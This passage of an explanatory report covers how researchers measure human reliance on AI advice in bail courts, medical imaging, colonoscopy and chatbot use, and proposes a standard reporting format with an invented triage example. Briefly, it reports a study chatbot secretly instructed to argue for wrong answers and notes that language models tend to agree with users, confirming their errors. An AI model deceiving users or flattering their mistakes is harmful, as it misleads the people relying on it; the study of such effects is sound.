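The score therefore prevents a net two errors per 100 cases, whatever *q* is. We still can't tell how good the judges are without the score, since both *q* and the number of errors they would make per 100 cases could be anywhere from 18 to 43. The calculation also can't separate the errors the score corrects from those it causes.

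In the real data, which covered 1,891 arrests, judges agreed with the recommendation in 70% of cases when they hadn't seen it and in 75% when they had. The number of errors they made did not change significantly. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that the best policy would have been to show the recommendation only for a small group with many risk factors. That would have prevented about one error per 100 cases compared with never showing it, so judges didn't lose much by mostly ignoring this program.

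The trial had no group in which the program decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for how its decisions would compare with those of judges. The program recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges working without it imposed bail in 25%, and following it automatically would have meant more unnecessary bail. When the outcome is a missed court date, judges do better than the program if unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrong release. When the outcome is a violent crime, they do better even if a wrong release is almost three times as bad as unnecessary bail. The program was not clearly better at any weighting of the two errors between 1 to 100 and 100 to 1.

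### A court where overrides do harm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a large mid-Atlantic city. They studied 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges, who all saw an algorithm's recommendation. Judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They did so about 12% of the time when it recommended release and more than half the time when it recommended detention.

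For each judge, Angelova and colleagues asked how many released defendants would have missed court or been rearrested if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, with the same share released. Some of the people the algorithm would have released were in jail, so the selective labels problem arises here too. To address it, the researchers relied on the court's rota, which assigns cases to judges almost at random, so that strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose that, among defendants with low scores, 14% of those released miss court or are rearrested under judges who release 70%, 15% under judges who release 80%, and 16% under judges who release 90%. Extending this trend suggests that the figure would be 17% if everyone in this group were released.

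On this estimate, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. In a survey, the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more to characteristics such as race.

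The result depends on the extended line. Without it, one could assume that everyone in jail would have behaved well, or that everyone would have offended, and the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. Angelova and colleagues got similar results from several other ways of extending the line, which is reassuring, but a reader who distrusts all of them learns almost nothing from the 37,855 cases.

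The two courts' results conflict less than they appear to. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only whether the algorithm ranks people better than judges do. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the program's recommendations as issued, including their tendency to be harsh. A program can rank people well and still recommend bail for too many of them. The mid-Atlantic algorithm was also developed and tested on local defendants and predicted their risk well, while the Dane County scores predicted risk poorly.

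Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city should therefore override less, but judges in Dane County have little reason to, even if their override rate were the same. Judges in neither study recorded a decision before seeing the advice, so we can't say which individual decisions the advice changed.

### Benefits forgone

A hospital that learns about its AI from incident reports will hear mostly about over-use, even if under-use does more damage. When following wrong advice causes a mistake, there is usually a victim, a record of the advice and somebody to blame, whereas a mistake made by ignoring good advice looks like ordinary human error or bad luck. In the X-ray example, the hospital might investigate all 0.6 induced errors per 100 cases and never notice the 12 per 100 that staff left uncorrected despite correct advice.

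These losses can be large. About 83% of the defendants in the mid-Atlantic city went free before trial. If the 2.4-point increase applies evenly to them, overrides led to about 750 more cases of missed court dates or new arrests in less than three and a half years. Each case was visible, but nothing in the court's files would have linked it to an override.

The Swedish screening trial gives a comparable figure for medicine. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, so a programme that screens 100,000 women without the AI finds about 140 fewer. No individual woman can know that her cancer is one of those 140. The figure doesn't mean that 140 women come to serious harm, because, as Sánchez points out, the trial didn't measure deaths or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused trouble).

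Angelova and colleagues cite similar evidence from other fields. Managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees, and most of doctors' departures from atrial fibrillation guidelines had no measurable justification. But they also cite a finding that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more. A departure from advice therefore can't be counted as a lost benefit until someone has shown that the advice was better.

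People may also respond to how visible a mistake would be. A judge's career can end if a released defendant commits a crime, but unnecessary detention rarely makes the news. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal shortly afterwards, and crime and missed court dates barely changed. Measuring reliance only during the campaign would therefore overestimate how much these judges use the algorithm in an ordinary month.

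To find missed benefits, a hospital can run the machine on a sample of cases without showing staff its answers, compare those answers with the staff's, and follow up the disagreements. This shows how much the machine could add. To measure how much it adds with the current staff, the hospital can withhold the advice from a random share of cases, as Dane County did.

### Effects that build up

A reliance study usually lasts an hour or two, so it treats the person's own skill as fixed. If people get worse at a task because a machine does part of it, they would get fewer cases right alone after the study ends.

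The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a 2025 study that Sánchez reviews, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI for other procedures, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

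This is worrying but weak evidence of lost skill. The centres didn't introduce the AI at random, and patients may have differed between the two periods. If doctors preferred to use the AI on patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, for example, the patients examined without it would have had fewer adenomas. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss lasts.

Even if the whole drop is real, it has to be weighed against the extra detections when the AI is on. In two randomised trials that Sánchez describes, AI raised the detection rate by 9 and 14 percentage points. If these figures hold, a centre that gains 9 points with the AI on and loses 6 with it off has a higher overall detection rate if it uses the AI in more than 40% of procedures. With a gain of 14 points, the threshold is 30%. The real threshold may be higher, because *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence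 in colonoscopy among endoscopists* mentions studies of routine practice that cast doubt on the gains seen in trials. A doctor who has become less attentive may also find less with the AI on. The loss matters most to a centre that has the AI in only one of its rooms, or to a doctor who moves to a hospital without it.

A smaller experiment suggests that some apparent losses of skill may be temporary. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) describes a four-week study. According to MIT News, 67 people judged whether headlines with pictures were real. They were 21 points more accurate while they could discuss an item with a chatbot. By the fourth week, their accuracy on new items immediately after using the chatbot had fallen by 15.3 points.

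Temporary carelessness after getting help explains this decline better than a loss of ability does. Participants also judged items alone before using the chatbot, and the study found no significant change in their performance on those items over the four weeks. If they had lost the skill, they should have done worse there too. The decline was mainly in spotting fake items, which also suggests carelessness, since someone who has stopped checking will tend to accept what they see. Tiredness at the end of a session could also contribute, though it would have to get worse from week to week. The practical lesson differs from that of the colonoscopy study. An employer might deal with temporary carelessness by keeping aided and unaided work in separate sessions, while lost skill would require regular practice without the machine.

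A hospital that monitors only induced and corrected errors could miss a loss of skill entirely. Suppose staff have worked for a few years with the machine that is wrong on 2% of cases. Working alone, they are now wrong in 35% of the cases the machine gets right, up from 27.5%, and right in 50% of the cases it gets wrong, down from 60%. They switch to its advice as readily as before. Corrected errors rise from 14.7 to 18.7 per 100 cases and induced errors fall from 0.6 to 0.5, so the machine seems more useful, even though the accuracy of staff using it has fallen from 86% to 83%.

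## Measuring reliance on chatbots and generated text

The measures described so far suit a machine that gives one answer to one question, such as whether an X-ray shows a tumour. A chatbot may reply with five paragraphs, four of them correct. If the user then asks about the fifth, copies two sentences into an email and ignores the rest, it is hard to say whether they followed the advice.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, explain why the usual measures fail for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. People go back and forth with a model, so no single moment separates their judgement from its advice. The output can be partly right. People also use the same model to write code and to get relationship advice, for which there may be no ground truth. By contrast, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and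 Papangelis review used a sequential protocol, and the underlying definition of appropriate reliance requires each piece of advice to be either correct or incorrect.

### Whether to ask, and how

In most of the experiments so far, every participant saw the advice. Chatbot users decide whether to ask, so researchers can measure how often they ask (the consulting rate) and how often they then adopt the answer.

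Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured both. They gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 participants worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half of the puzzles, chosen at random, and argue for the tempting wrong answer on the rest.

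Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny in place of their own intuition and reasoning.

The 80% adoption rate greatly exaggerates how many errors the chatbot caused. It leaves out everyone who didn't ask, and people probably ask more often when they are stuck. Many would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. For every 100 puzzles where the chatbot was set to be wrong, participants adopted its answer about 42 times. They got 68 or 69 of the 100 wrong, compared with 54 for people working alone, so access caused only about 14 extra errors. This comparison is more reliable than the adoption rate because Shaw and Nave randomly assigned access to the chatbot, while participants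 chose when to ask it.

When the chatbot was right, accuracy rose from 46% to 71%. So participants with access did about five points better overall, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time. If they behaved the same way at other error rates, access would help whenever the chatbot was right on more than about 36% of puzzles.

In a later experiment with 450 people, some participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each right answer and found out immediately whether they were right.

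| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong chatbot answers that participants rejected after asking | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Accuracy without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |

Judging by the first row, reward and feedback doubled people's resistance to wrong answers. But a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 19 points in the rewarded group and 12 points in the other. The rewarded participants solved more puzzles alone, so they had more right answers to lose. (The difference between 19 and 12 could be due to chance, because each participant solved only one puzzle without the chatbot.)

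A consulting rate also leaves out how people ask. Someone who asks about a headache without mentioning a stiff neck may get advice that would suit most headaches but is dangerous for this patient. Suppose a model names the right illness in 90 of 100 cases when it gets the full description, but in only 60 of 100 conversations with patients, and 50 patients end up with the right answer. Thirty of the 40 points are lost before the patient has any good advice to follow, so telling patients to trust the model more would recover at most ten. A comparison of people's final answers with the model's own score, like the one for GPT-4o in the ChatBench data, can't separate these two losses unless the researcher also scores what the model told each person.

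### Answers that are partly right

Suppose a tenant who wants to move out asks a chatbot for the rules and gets five claims. One, about the notice period, is false because the tenant's lease requires two months. The tenant then writes to the landlord.

| Claim | True? | Does the tenant act on it? | Cost of getting it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice must be in writing | Yes | Yes | $1,000 |
| One month's notice is enough | No | Yes | $1,000 |
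| The letter must state the moving date | Yes | Yes | $20 |
| The tenant may attend the final inspection | Yes | No | $200 |
| The landlord must return the deposit within 30 days | Yes | Yes | $20 |

A researcher could score this by the share of the answer the tenant used. The tenant's judgement would then look perfect, because the tenant used 80% of an answer that was 80% right.

Scoring claim by claim gives a much worse result. The tenant accepted the only false claim and ignored one of the four true ones, so over-reliance is 100% and under-reliance is 25%. These rates depend on how the researcher divides the text. If the researcher counts the claims about writing and the moving date as one, under-reliance rises to 33%, although the tenant did nothing different.

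The researcher could also add up the costs. Accepting the false claim costs $1,000 and ignoring the true one costs $200, so over-use accounts for most of the total. If the false claim had been the one about the deposit, over-use would have cost only $20, and under-use would have cost more.

All three scores leave out what the tenant would have done without the chatbot. If the tenant would otherwise have given notice by phone, the first claim helped them avoid a $1,000 mistake, and avoiding that mistake makes up for the false claim.

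For drafts and code, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the output the user keeps. One measure is edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the machine's draft into the final text. Another is a score for similarity in meaning, which researchers can calculate for each sentence or paragraph. Both are easy to compute from stored text, but neither shows whether the user made the changes that mattered. Replacing "one month" with "two months" in the tenant's letter saves $1,000 but changes only two words, far fewer than rewriting the whole letter in a friendlier tone, which saves nothing. A programmer can rename every variable and still leave a security flaw in the code. Someone who reads a chatbot's outline before writing an essay may use most of its ideas without keeping any of its words.

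### Declining to answer

The measures in earlier sections assume that people always give an answer. Outside an experiment, people can often decline to answer, and access to a chatbot may make them less willing to do so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, tests this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline any of them. The researchers chose details that online texts rarely mention, so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong.

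In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult one. The table shows the results of a later experiment, in which some participants earned $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. (The share of wrong answers is what remains after subtracting the other two.)

| | No money, no AI | No money, with AI | Money, no AI | Money, with AI |
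|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| Declined | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Wrong | 40% | 87% | 32% | 76% |

Without money at stake, access to the AI lowered accuracy by 17 points but raised the share of wrong answers by 47 points. The 30-point difference came from questions that people would otherwise have declined to answer. Reporting only accuracy would miss these errors, because "I don't know" and a wrong answer are scored the same. They also don't count as induced errors, because the advice didn't overturn a correct first answer.

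How much this matters depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right exceeds the loss from a wrong answer divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a right one. In this experiment the threshold is 50%. Participants playing for money were right on 46% of the questions they answered without the AI and 17% of those they answered with it. Per 100 questions, they lost about $0.50 without the AI and $6 with it. If a wrong answer did nine times as much harm as a right one did good, as it might for a doctor, the threshold would be 90%.

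These numbers don't estimate the harm that chatbots do in everyday use. Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the model fails on, so that nobody could explain people's declining to answer less often as sensible use of a good tool. They also tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question but often got the other five right. If people were equally willing to use answers from a model that is right five times in six, most of the questions they would otherwise decline would get a right answer. Nobody has yet tested whether people would decline as rarely with a model that is usually right.

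Declining is also hard to measure. In the one experiment that asked participants for their confidence after every question, people without the AI declined only 17% of the time. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that the confidence question encouraged guessing, and when they dropped it, the rate was 32%. They also had to classify the answers by hand, counting a blank as declining and "green?" as an answer, because two language models they tried were unreliable.

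### Confidence and awareness

A chatbot's answer usually comes with fluent reasons, which can make people more certain without making them more accurate. In the film experiment with confidence ratings, participants without money at stake rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it, while the share of right answers fell from 28% to 10%. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, confidence rose from 65 to 77, even though half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

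Measuring confidence can also reveal harm that a switch rate misses, such as when a machine confirms a doctor's wrong diagnosis and the doctor orders no further test. Chatbots may often confirm errors in this way because language models tend to agree with their users, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out. A rise in confidence is a problem only if accuracy doesn't rise with it, so researchers need to measure both.

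A researcher can measure how much of the influence comes from the reasons by removing them. In one experiment, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) replaces the conversation with a single line naming one answer as correct. The last question is the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always contradicts that answer. This tests whether an assertion without reasons can move people away from something they know. But the method requires participants to answer before they see the advice, and people often turn to a chatbot before they have an answer.

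People may also fail to notice how much a chatbot influences them. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, Ren (2026) had 342 students answer 24 multiple-choice questions. One group worked alone. The other two gave a first answer, consulted ChatGPT and then answered again. Before answering again, one of these two groups also had to write down their own reasons, which parts of ChatGPT's explanation had evidence behind them, and what would make them reject its recommendation. ChatGPT's final recommendation was right 67% of the time in both groups. Students who did this writing adopted 40% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 62% for those who did not.

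Students also rated how much the AI had influenced each answer. These ratings matched their behaviour more closely in the reflection group (a correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.24). This correlation measures awareness, which is separate from reliance because a student who copies everything can report it as accurately as one who copies nothing.

Ren's study can't support its conclusion that students without the reflection questions tended to underestimate their reliance. The ratings run from 1 to 7 and behaviour was measured as a percentage, so Ren converted both into scores relative to the average student in the two ChatGPT groups. Such scores can show that one group underestimates its reliance more than the other, but not that students underestimate it in general. Because the two groups are the same size, their average discrepancies should add up to zero, but the reported values are −0.22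 and −0.02.

The figure for behaviour is doubtful too. Ren defines it as the share of final answers that match ChatGPT's, and reports 59% for the group without reflection. But given that group's accuracy and the number of wrong recommendations it adopted, at least 80% of its answers must have matched. The 59% nearly equals the reported share of cases in which students revised their answer towards the advice, so the paper probably compares awareness with switching.

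The drop in adopted wrong recommendations doesn't depend on these figures. The reflection group adopted about 8 fewer wrong recommendations per 100 questions but got only 2.7 more answers right, a gain that could be due to chance. With four options, a student can reject a wrong recommendation and still pick another wrong answer. Reflection took 18 seconds per question, or about 11 minutes for each additional right answer if the gain is real.

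### Signs of checking

When researchers can't record a first answer, they can look for signs that people check what they read. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking whether users click on sources or ask follow-up questions. In Ren's study, the number of follow-up questions would have been a poor guide. The two groups of students had about 2.3 and 2.4 exchanges per question with ChatGPT, but one group adopted far more of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations.

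*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) links people's behaviour while using a chatbot to a separate measure of their over-reliance, and identifies five patterns associated with it. A developer might eventually use such patterns to warn users during a conversation. But an expert who copies a paragraph unchecked because they know it is right can leave the same log as a careless beginner. Logs also don't record checking done elsewhere. Marcoccia and colleagues, for example, don't know whether participants who rejected the AI's answer had looked it up online.

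The share of claims that people check doesn't show how well they check them. To measure that, researchers can plant false claims in a text and count how many of them people catch, but they also have to count objections to true claims. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 41% of three-point errors and objected to 10% of correct ratings. At those rates, people given 100 claims, 20 of them false, would catch about 8 false claims and object to 8 true ones. If they deleted everything they objected to, and deleting a true claim did as much harm as keeping a false one, their checking would achieve almost nothing.

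Finding planted errors is also different from noticing omissions. A tenant may check all five of the chatbot's claims and never learn that the lease requires professional cleaning.

### When there is no right answer

For advice on careers or relationships, Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by what happens to the user. Researchers would ask people, possibly weeks later, whether they reached their goals and how they felt. By this standard, people over-rely if they rely on the model and don't get the outcome they wanted, and under-rely if they don't rely on it and miss an outcome that relying on it would have given them.

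The definition of under-reliance requires that the model would have helped, but the definition of over-reliance doesn't require that the person would have done better without it. Someone who follows sensible advice for a job interview and loses to a stronger candidate has over-relied by this definition. This again judges reliance in hindsight, and the problem is harder to correct here because nobody knows how the interview would have gone without the advice.

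Researchers can test whether a chatbot helps by giving a random half of the participants access to it. If 40% of people with access and 35% of people without it have found a job after three months, access probably helped, provided that the groups are large enough. Researchers don't need to record participants' answers before they see the advice, or judge which advice was good. But the comparison can't show who relied too much on the chatbot, or whether people with access would have done better by following it less. It also treats people's goals as fixed, although talking to a chatbot may change what they want.

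### When a claim is worth checking

For factual claims, a normative baseline can start from the value of checking. Let *p* be the chance that a claim is false, *d* the chance that a check reveals this, *L* the loss from acting on the false claim, and *c* the cost of the check. Let *f* be the chance that a check makes the person reject a true claim, and *G* the loss from doing so. Checking is worthwhile if

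*p·d·L* − (1 − *p*)·*f·G* > *c*.

Suppose one in five of the chatbot's claims about leases is false. Suppose also that checking a claim takes $5 worth of time, has a 90% chance of exposing the claim if it is false, and never makes the tenant reject a true one.

| Loss if the claim is false | Expected saving from a check | Worth $5? | Worth checking if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|---|
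| $1,000 | $180 | Yes | 0.6% |
| $200 | $36 | Yes | 2.8% |
| $20 | $3.60 | No | 28% |

Over-reliance then means acting on a claim without checking it when a check was worth the effort. Under-reliance means spending time on checks that aren't worth it, or discarding a claim that was worth using. By this standard, the tenant relied too much on the claim about one month's notice, but it was reasonable to accept the claim about the deposit unchecked. Both judgments would hold even if the first claim had been true and the second false.

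The hardest number to find is *p*. A researcher has to collect answers to the questions that people in this setting ask, and have experts label the claims. An average error rate isn't enough, because a chatbot may be reliable on general law but not on what a particular lease requires. The chance of error also changes during a conversation, since a tenant who finds one false claim has reason to think the others are less reliable. And checking several claims can take no more effort than checking one, if one look at the lease would settle them all.

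By the same calculation, Shaw and Nave's participants look more reasonable than the phrase "cognitive surrender" suggests. Suppose someone values their time at $12 an hour and needs 30 seconds to check a puzzle, which costs them 10 cents. If they expect the chatbot to be wrong one time in ten, checking for a $0.20 reward is worth at most 2 cents (plus a slightly better chance in the lottery). Even if they knew it was wrong half the time, they would only break even. Participants without a reward had no financial reason to check.

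If a claim is impossible or impractical to check, the user can only use it or leave the question open, and the threshold for declining applies. But in many professional uses, checking takes little effort compared with the possible loss. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who unknowingly filed a court brief with six citations that a language model had invented. Looking up a case takes minutes, and citing an invented one can damage both the client's case and the lawyer's career. By this baseline, filing the citations unchecked would have been over-reliance even if all six cases had existed.

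## Reporting in a common form: what standardisation would require

A hospital can measure reliance on machine advice carefully and still publish the result in a form that nobody else can use. Other researchers may not even find it, because the field has no consistent terminology. Jackson and colleagues therefore picked out 20 relevant papers by hand and adjusted their search until it found all of them. The search returned 10,027 records, of which they kept 45. Eckhardt and colleagues describe the state of the research as "rather chaotic and unstructured" and note that researchers have no clear guidance on how to conduct it.

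A common form could have five levels. A researcher could adopt the first one tomorrow, while the last would take years.

| Level | Contents | Main cost | Who could maintain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record | Every trial, in a file that others can reanalyse | Protecting the people in the file | Research archives and, for logs, the machine's developer |
| 2. Core measures | A few measures with fixed denominators | Getting people to agree on them | A panel of researchers, users and people affected by the decisions |
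| 3. Baseline | The standard of correct use, with its inputs and uncertainty | More cases and expert labels | The organisation that uses the machine |
| 4. Reference tasks | Shared cases with known machine errors, run in many places | Labelling the cases and replacing old ones | A professional body |
| 5. Validation | Evidence that the score predicts results in use | Trials at many sites | Health services and public funders |

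### The record and the core measures

A common format would need to record the person's first answer, the machine's advice, the person's final answer, the ground truth, the payoff and the information the person saw for every trial. It would also need an anonymous code for each person, the order of the trials and the version of the machine. To suit chatbots, it would have to accept "gave no first answer", "didn't ask the machine" and "declined to answer" as valid entries.

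Anyone can use this file to calculate any measure, even though published rates can't be converted into one another. Guo and colleagues could recalculate the results of three old experiments because the original researchers had shared their data. The file also shows how well the machine does alone, which researchers often leave out.

The software that runs an experiment usually stores most of this already. Privacy is the harder problem, at least when the participants are professionals. In a court with 62 judges, a colleague who remembers a few cases could work out which code belongs to whom, and a nurse's list of wrong answers could be used in a lawsuit. An archive could publish only the totals for each combination of right and wrong answers, and give approved researchers access to the full file. The totals are enough to calculate the core measures, but not to test whether a clue such as a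 metal implant shows when the machine is wrong.

For machines already in use, part of the record could come from logs. In June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft. Its European counterpart, Part 1 of the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, had gone out for comment. A log can store what the machine recommended and, if the interface asks for it, what the person decided. It will contain the person's first answer, given before seeing the recommendation, only if the interface is designed to collect it.

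The second level is a short list of measures that every study reports:

- the accuracy of the person alone, the machine alone and the two together, over all cases
- induced errors and corrected errors, per 100 cases
- relative AI reliance, with the number of wrong first answers that met right advice
- relative self-reliance, with the number of right first answers that met wrong advice

If one kind of mistake is worse than another, researchers should also report each kind separately. They can add measures to the list but not replace any. The calculations take very little work, but people have to agree on the list, and many older studies will never be comparable with the new ones.

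Medicine has dealt with a similar problem through core outcome sets, which are short lists of outcomes that every trial of a given disease should measure. Arthritis researchers agreed on an early one in the 1990s because trials of arthritis drugs measured too many different things to be compared. The COMET Initiative, founded in 2010, keeps a public database of these sets and publishes guidance on developing them. Developers typically collect the outcomes used in past trials, ask clinicians, researchers and patients to rate the importance of each over several rounds, and settle what remains at a meeting. They then choose how to measure each outcome.

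Reliance researchers would do well to follow the same order, agreeing first on what a study has to answer, such as how many errors the advice added and how many it removed. Raees and Papangelis argue for a consensus on metrics, but a vote on formulas would mostly show which ones are popular. Agreeing on the questions is easier, and most of the formulas follow from them.

The people affected by the decisions should take part too. The arthritis set left out fatigue until patients joined the process and explained how much it mattered to them. A patient in an emergency department might point out that every false alarm about somebody else makes their own wait longer, which researchers counting errors could easily overlook.

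### Baselines, reference tasks and validation

At the third level, researchers may use the terms over-reliance and under-reliance only if they name the baseline. They must list its inputs (error rates, shared evidence, ground truth, the seriousness of errors, and effort), state where each one came from, and give the range of values for which the verdict holds. This would stop a hospital from training its staff on a verdict that holds only elsewhere. The baseline is no longer valid once the developer changes the machine. A standards body should prescribe the form and leave the values to the organisation that uses the machine, because the seriousness of an error differs between a hospital and a bank.

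A reference task is a set of cases, stored with the machine's answers, that many sites give to their own staff. Medical laboratories make a similar comparison when an organiser sends them all the same blood sample. If nurses in two cities respond differently to the same advice on the same cases, the difference can't come from the machine. Shared tasks would also show how far results from novices carry over to professionals. Raees and Papangelis classify the participants as novices in 20 of their 22 experiments.

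The maintainer knows how often the stored answers are wrong, but can't know the overlap in advance, because that depends on which mistakes people make. A reference group therefore has to judge every case alone first. Suppose five experts label 300 chest X-rays and 50 radiologists then read 60 each. At $10 a reading, roughly what Agarwal and colleagues paid, the labels cost $15,000 and the readings $30,000. The maintainer would have to replace some of the cases regularly, since staff will remember them and training courses will start to teach them. (It matters less if a developer trains a new AI on the cases, because the set uses the stored answers of an old one.)

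To validate a measure, researchers need to check whether people who score well on it in a study also benefit more from the machine's advice at work. Hardly anyone has the data to do this. Of the 45 medical studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 26 were surveys, 17 took place in simulated settings and only two took place in real clinics.

Researchers could test whether hospitals with better reliance scores gain more from the machine by measuring reliance at many hospitals and withholding the advice from a random share of patients at each. They would need about 29 hospitals for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between score and gain, and about 85 for a correlation of 0.3. Only a health service or a large public funder could pay for such a study, and only for a few kinds of machine. Everyone else would have to use the result and argue that their own machine is similar.

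### A one-page report on an invented triage tool

Suppose a hospital tests a tool that rates patients arriving at the emergency department as "urgent" or "can wait", and a nurse makes the final decision. The tool and everything else in this report are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool | Version 3.2, which shows a rating without reasons or a probability |
| Participants | 24 triage nurses on normal pay, 50 patient records each, no feedback until the end |
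| Cases | 1,200 consecutive patients at this hospital, 300 of them urgent; no planted errors |
| Order | The nurse sees age, symptoms and vital signs, answers, sees the rating and may revise |
| Ground truth | Two senior doctors who saw the full hospital record but not the rating; a third settled disagreements |
| Cost of errors | 10 for a missed urgent patient and 1 for a false alarm, set by the patient safety committee after consulting patients |
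| Accuracy | Nurses 84.5%, tool 89.5%, nurses with the tool 89.0% |
| Corrected errors per 100 cases | 7.0 (2.5 missed urgent patients, 4.5 false alarms) |
| Induced errors per 100 cases | 2.5 (1.0 missed urgent patients, 1.5 false alarms) |
| Relative AI reliance | 84 of 156, or 54% (95% interval 46% to 61%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 66 of 96, or 69% (59% to 77%) |
| Baseline | Treat the patient as urgent if either the nurse or the tool says so |
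| Harm per 1,000 patients | Nurses 605, tool 375, nurses with the tool 425, baseline 265 |
| Verdict | Nurses follow the tool's warnings too seldom (48 of 120) and its reassurances too often (66 of 132) |
| When the verdict holds | If a missed urgent patient is more than 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm (2.4 to 8.3) |
| Effect of answering first | 24 other nurses saw the rating from the start and missed 15% of urgent patients instead of 14% (difference −5 to +7 points) |
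| Reference tasks | Not run |
| Validation | None yet; the hospital plans to withhold the rating on random shifts for six months |

The hospital attaches the counts, so readers can check the arithmetic or replace the costs with their own.

| First answer, advice, final answer | Urgent patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right | 216 | 702 |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | 12 | 18 |
| Wrong, right, right | 30 | 54 |
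| Wrong, right, wrong | 18 | 54 |
| Right, wrong, wrong | 12 | 18 |
| Right, wrong, right | 12 | 54 |
| Right, right, wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, wrong, right | 0 | 0 |

Nurses with the tool are almost as accurate as the tool alone, but they do 13% more harm because they miss more urgent patients. The switch rate would have hidden this problem, because the nurses followed the tool in 45% of disagreements, close to the 48% the baseline calls for. Under the baseline, they would have followed every warning and no reassurance, but they followed some of each.

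The figure of 4.5 comes from the 66 patients whom the nurses first rated urgent and then downgraded after the tool's reassurance. Twelve were urgent and 54 weren't, so downgrading them was a mistake if a miss is more than 54/12 = 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The verdict about warnings holds for any ratio above 3, because 18 of the 72 warnings the nurses rejected were right and 54 were wrong.

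With the tool, the nurses rate 290 in 1,000 patients as urgent, compared with 405 under the baseline. If the longer queue under the baseline would delay patients who really are urgent, a false alarm should carry a weight above 1. If that weight is more than about 2.2, the nurses were right to accept the reassurances.

The report describes the group and can't be used to grade individuals. On average, each nurse had only four cases where their first answer was right and the tool was wrong, so a single decision moves a nurse's self-reliance by 25 points. The intervals are also calculated as if every decision were independent, which makes them too narrow if nurses differ a lot.

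### Reporting guidelines in medicine

Medical journals already have two guidelines that cover part of this. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, extends the standard checklist for randomised trials to trials of AI. It asks researchers to state the version of the AI, the expertise its users needed and how its output contributed to decisions. It also asks them to describe any analysis of the AI's errors or justify not having done one. DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, is for small early studies of AI decision support with real patients. It comes closer to covering reliance because it asks how far users agreed with the system, when and why they did not follow its recommendations, and whether they changed their minds because of it.

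Both guidelines specify what researchers should describe but let them choose the measure. Neither requires a baseline or a first answer on every case. A study of 100 cases could comply with DECIDE-AI by reporting 84% agreement and discussing a few of the disagreements. Two earlier examples showed that 84% agreement is compatible with six induced errors or with none.

Two extra items would be enough to fill these gaps. One could require researchers to report the eight counts, and the other could require anyone who writes "over-reliance" to name the standard they used. Journals and researchers already know both documents, so an extension would probably spread faster than a new guideline. However, it would cover only published medical studies, so it wouldn't help a hospital that buys a tool based on the vendor's brochure.

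### What the EU AI Act requires

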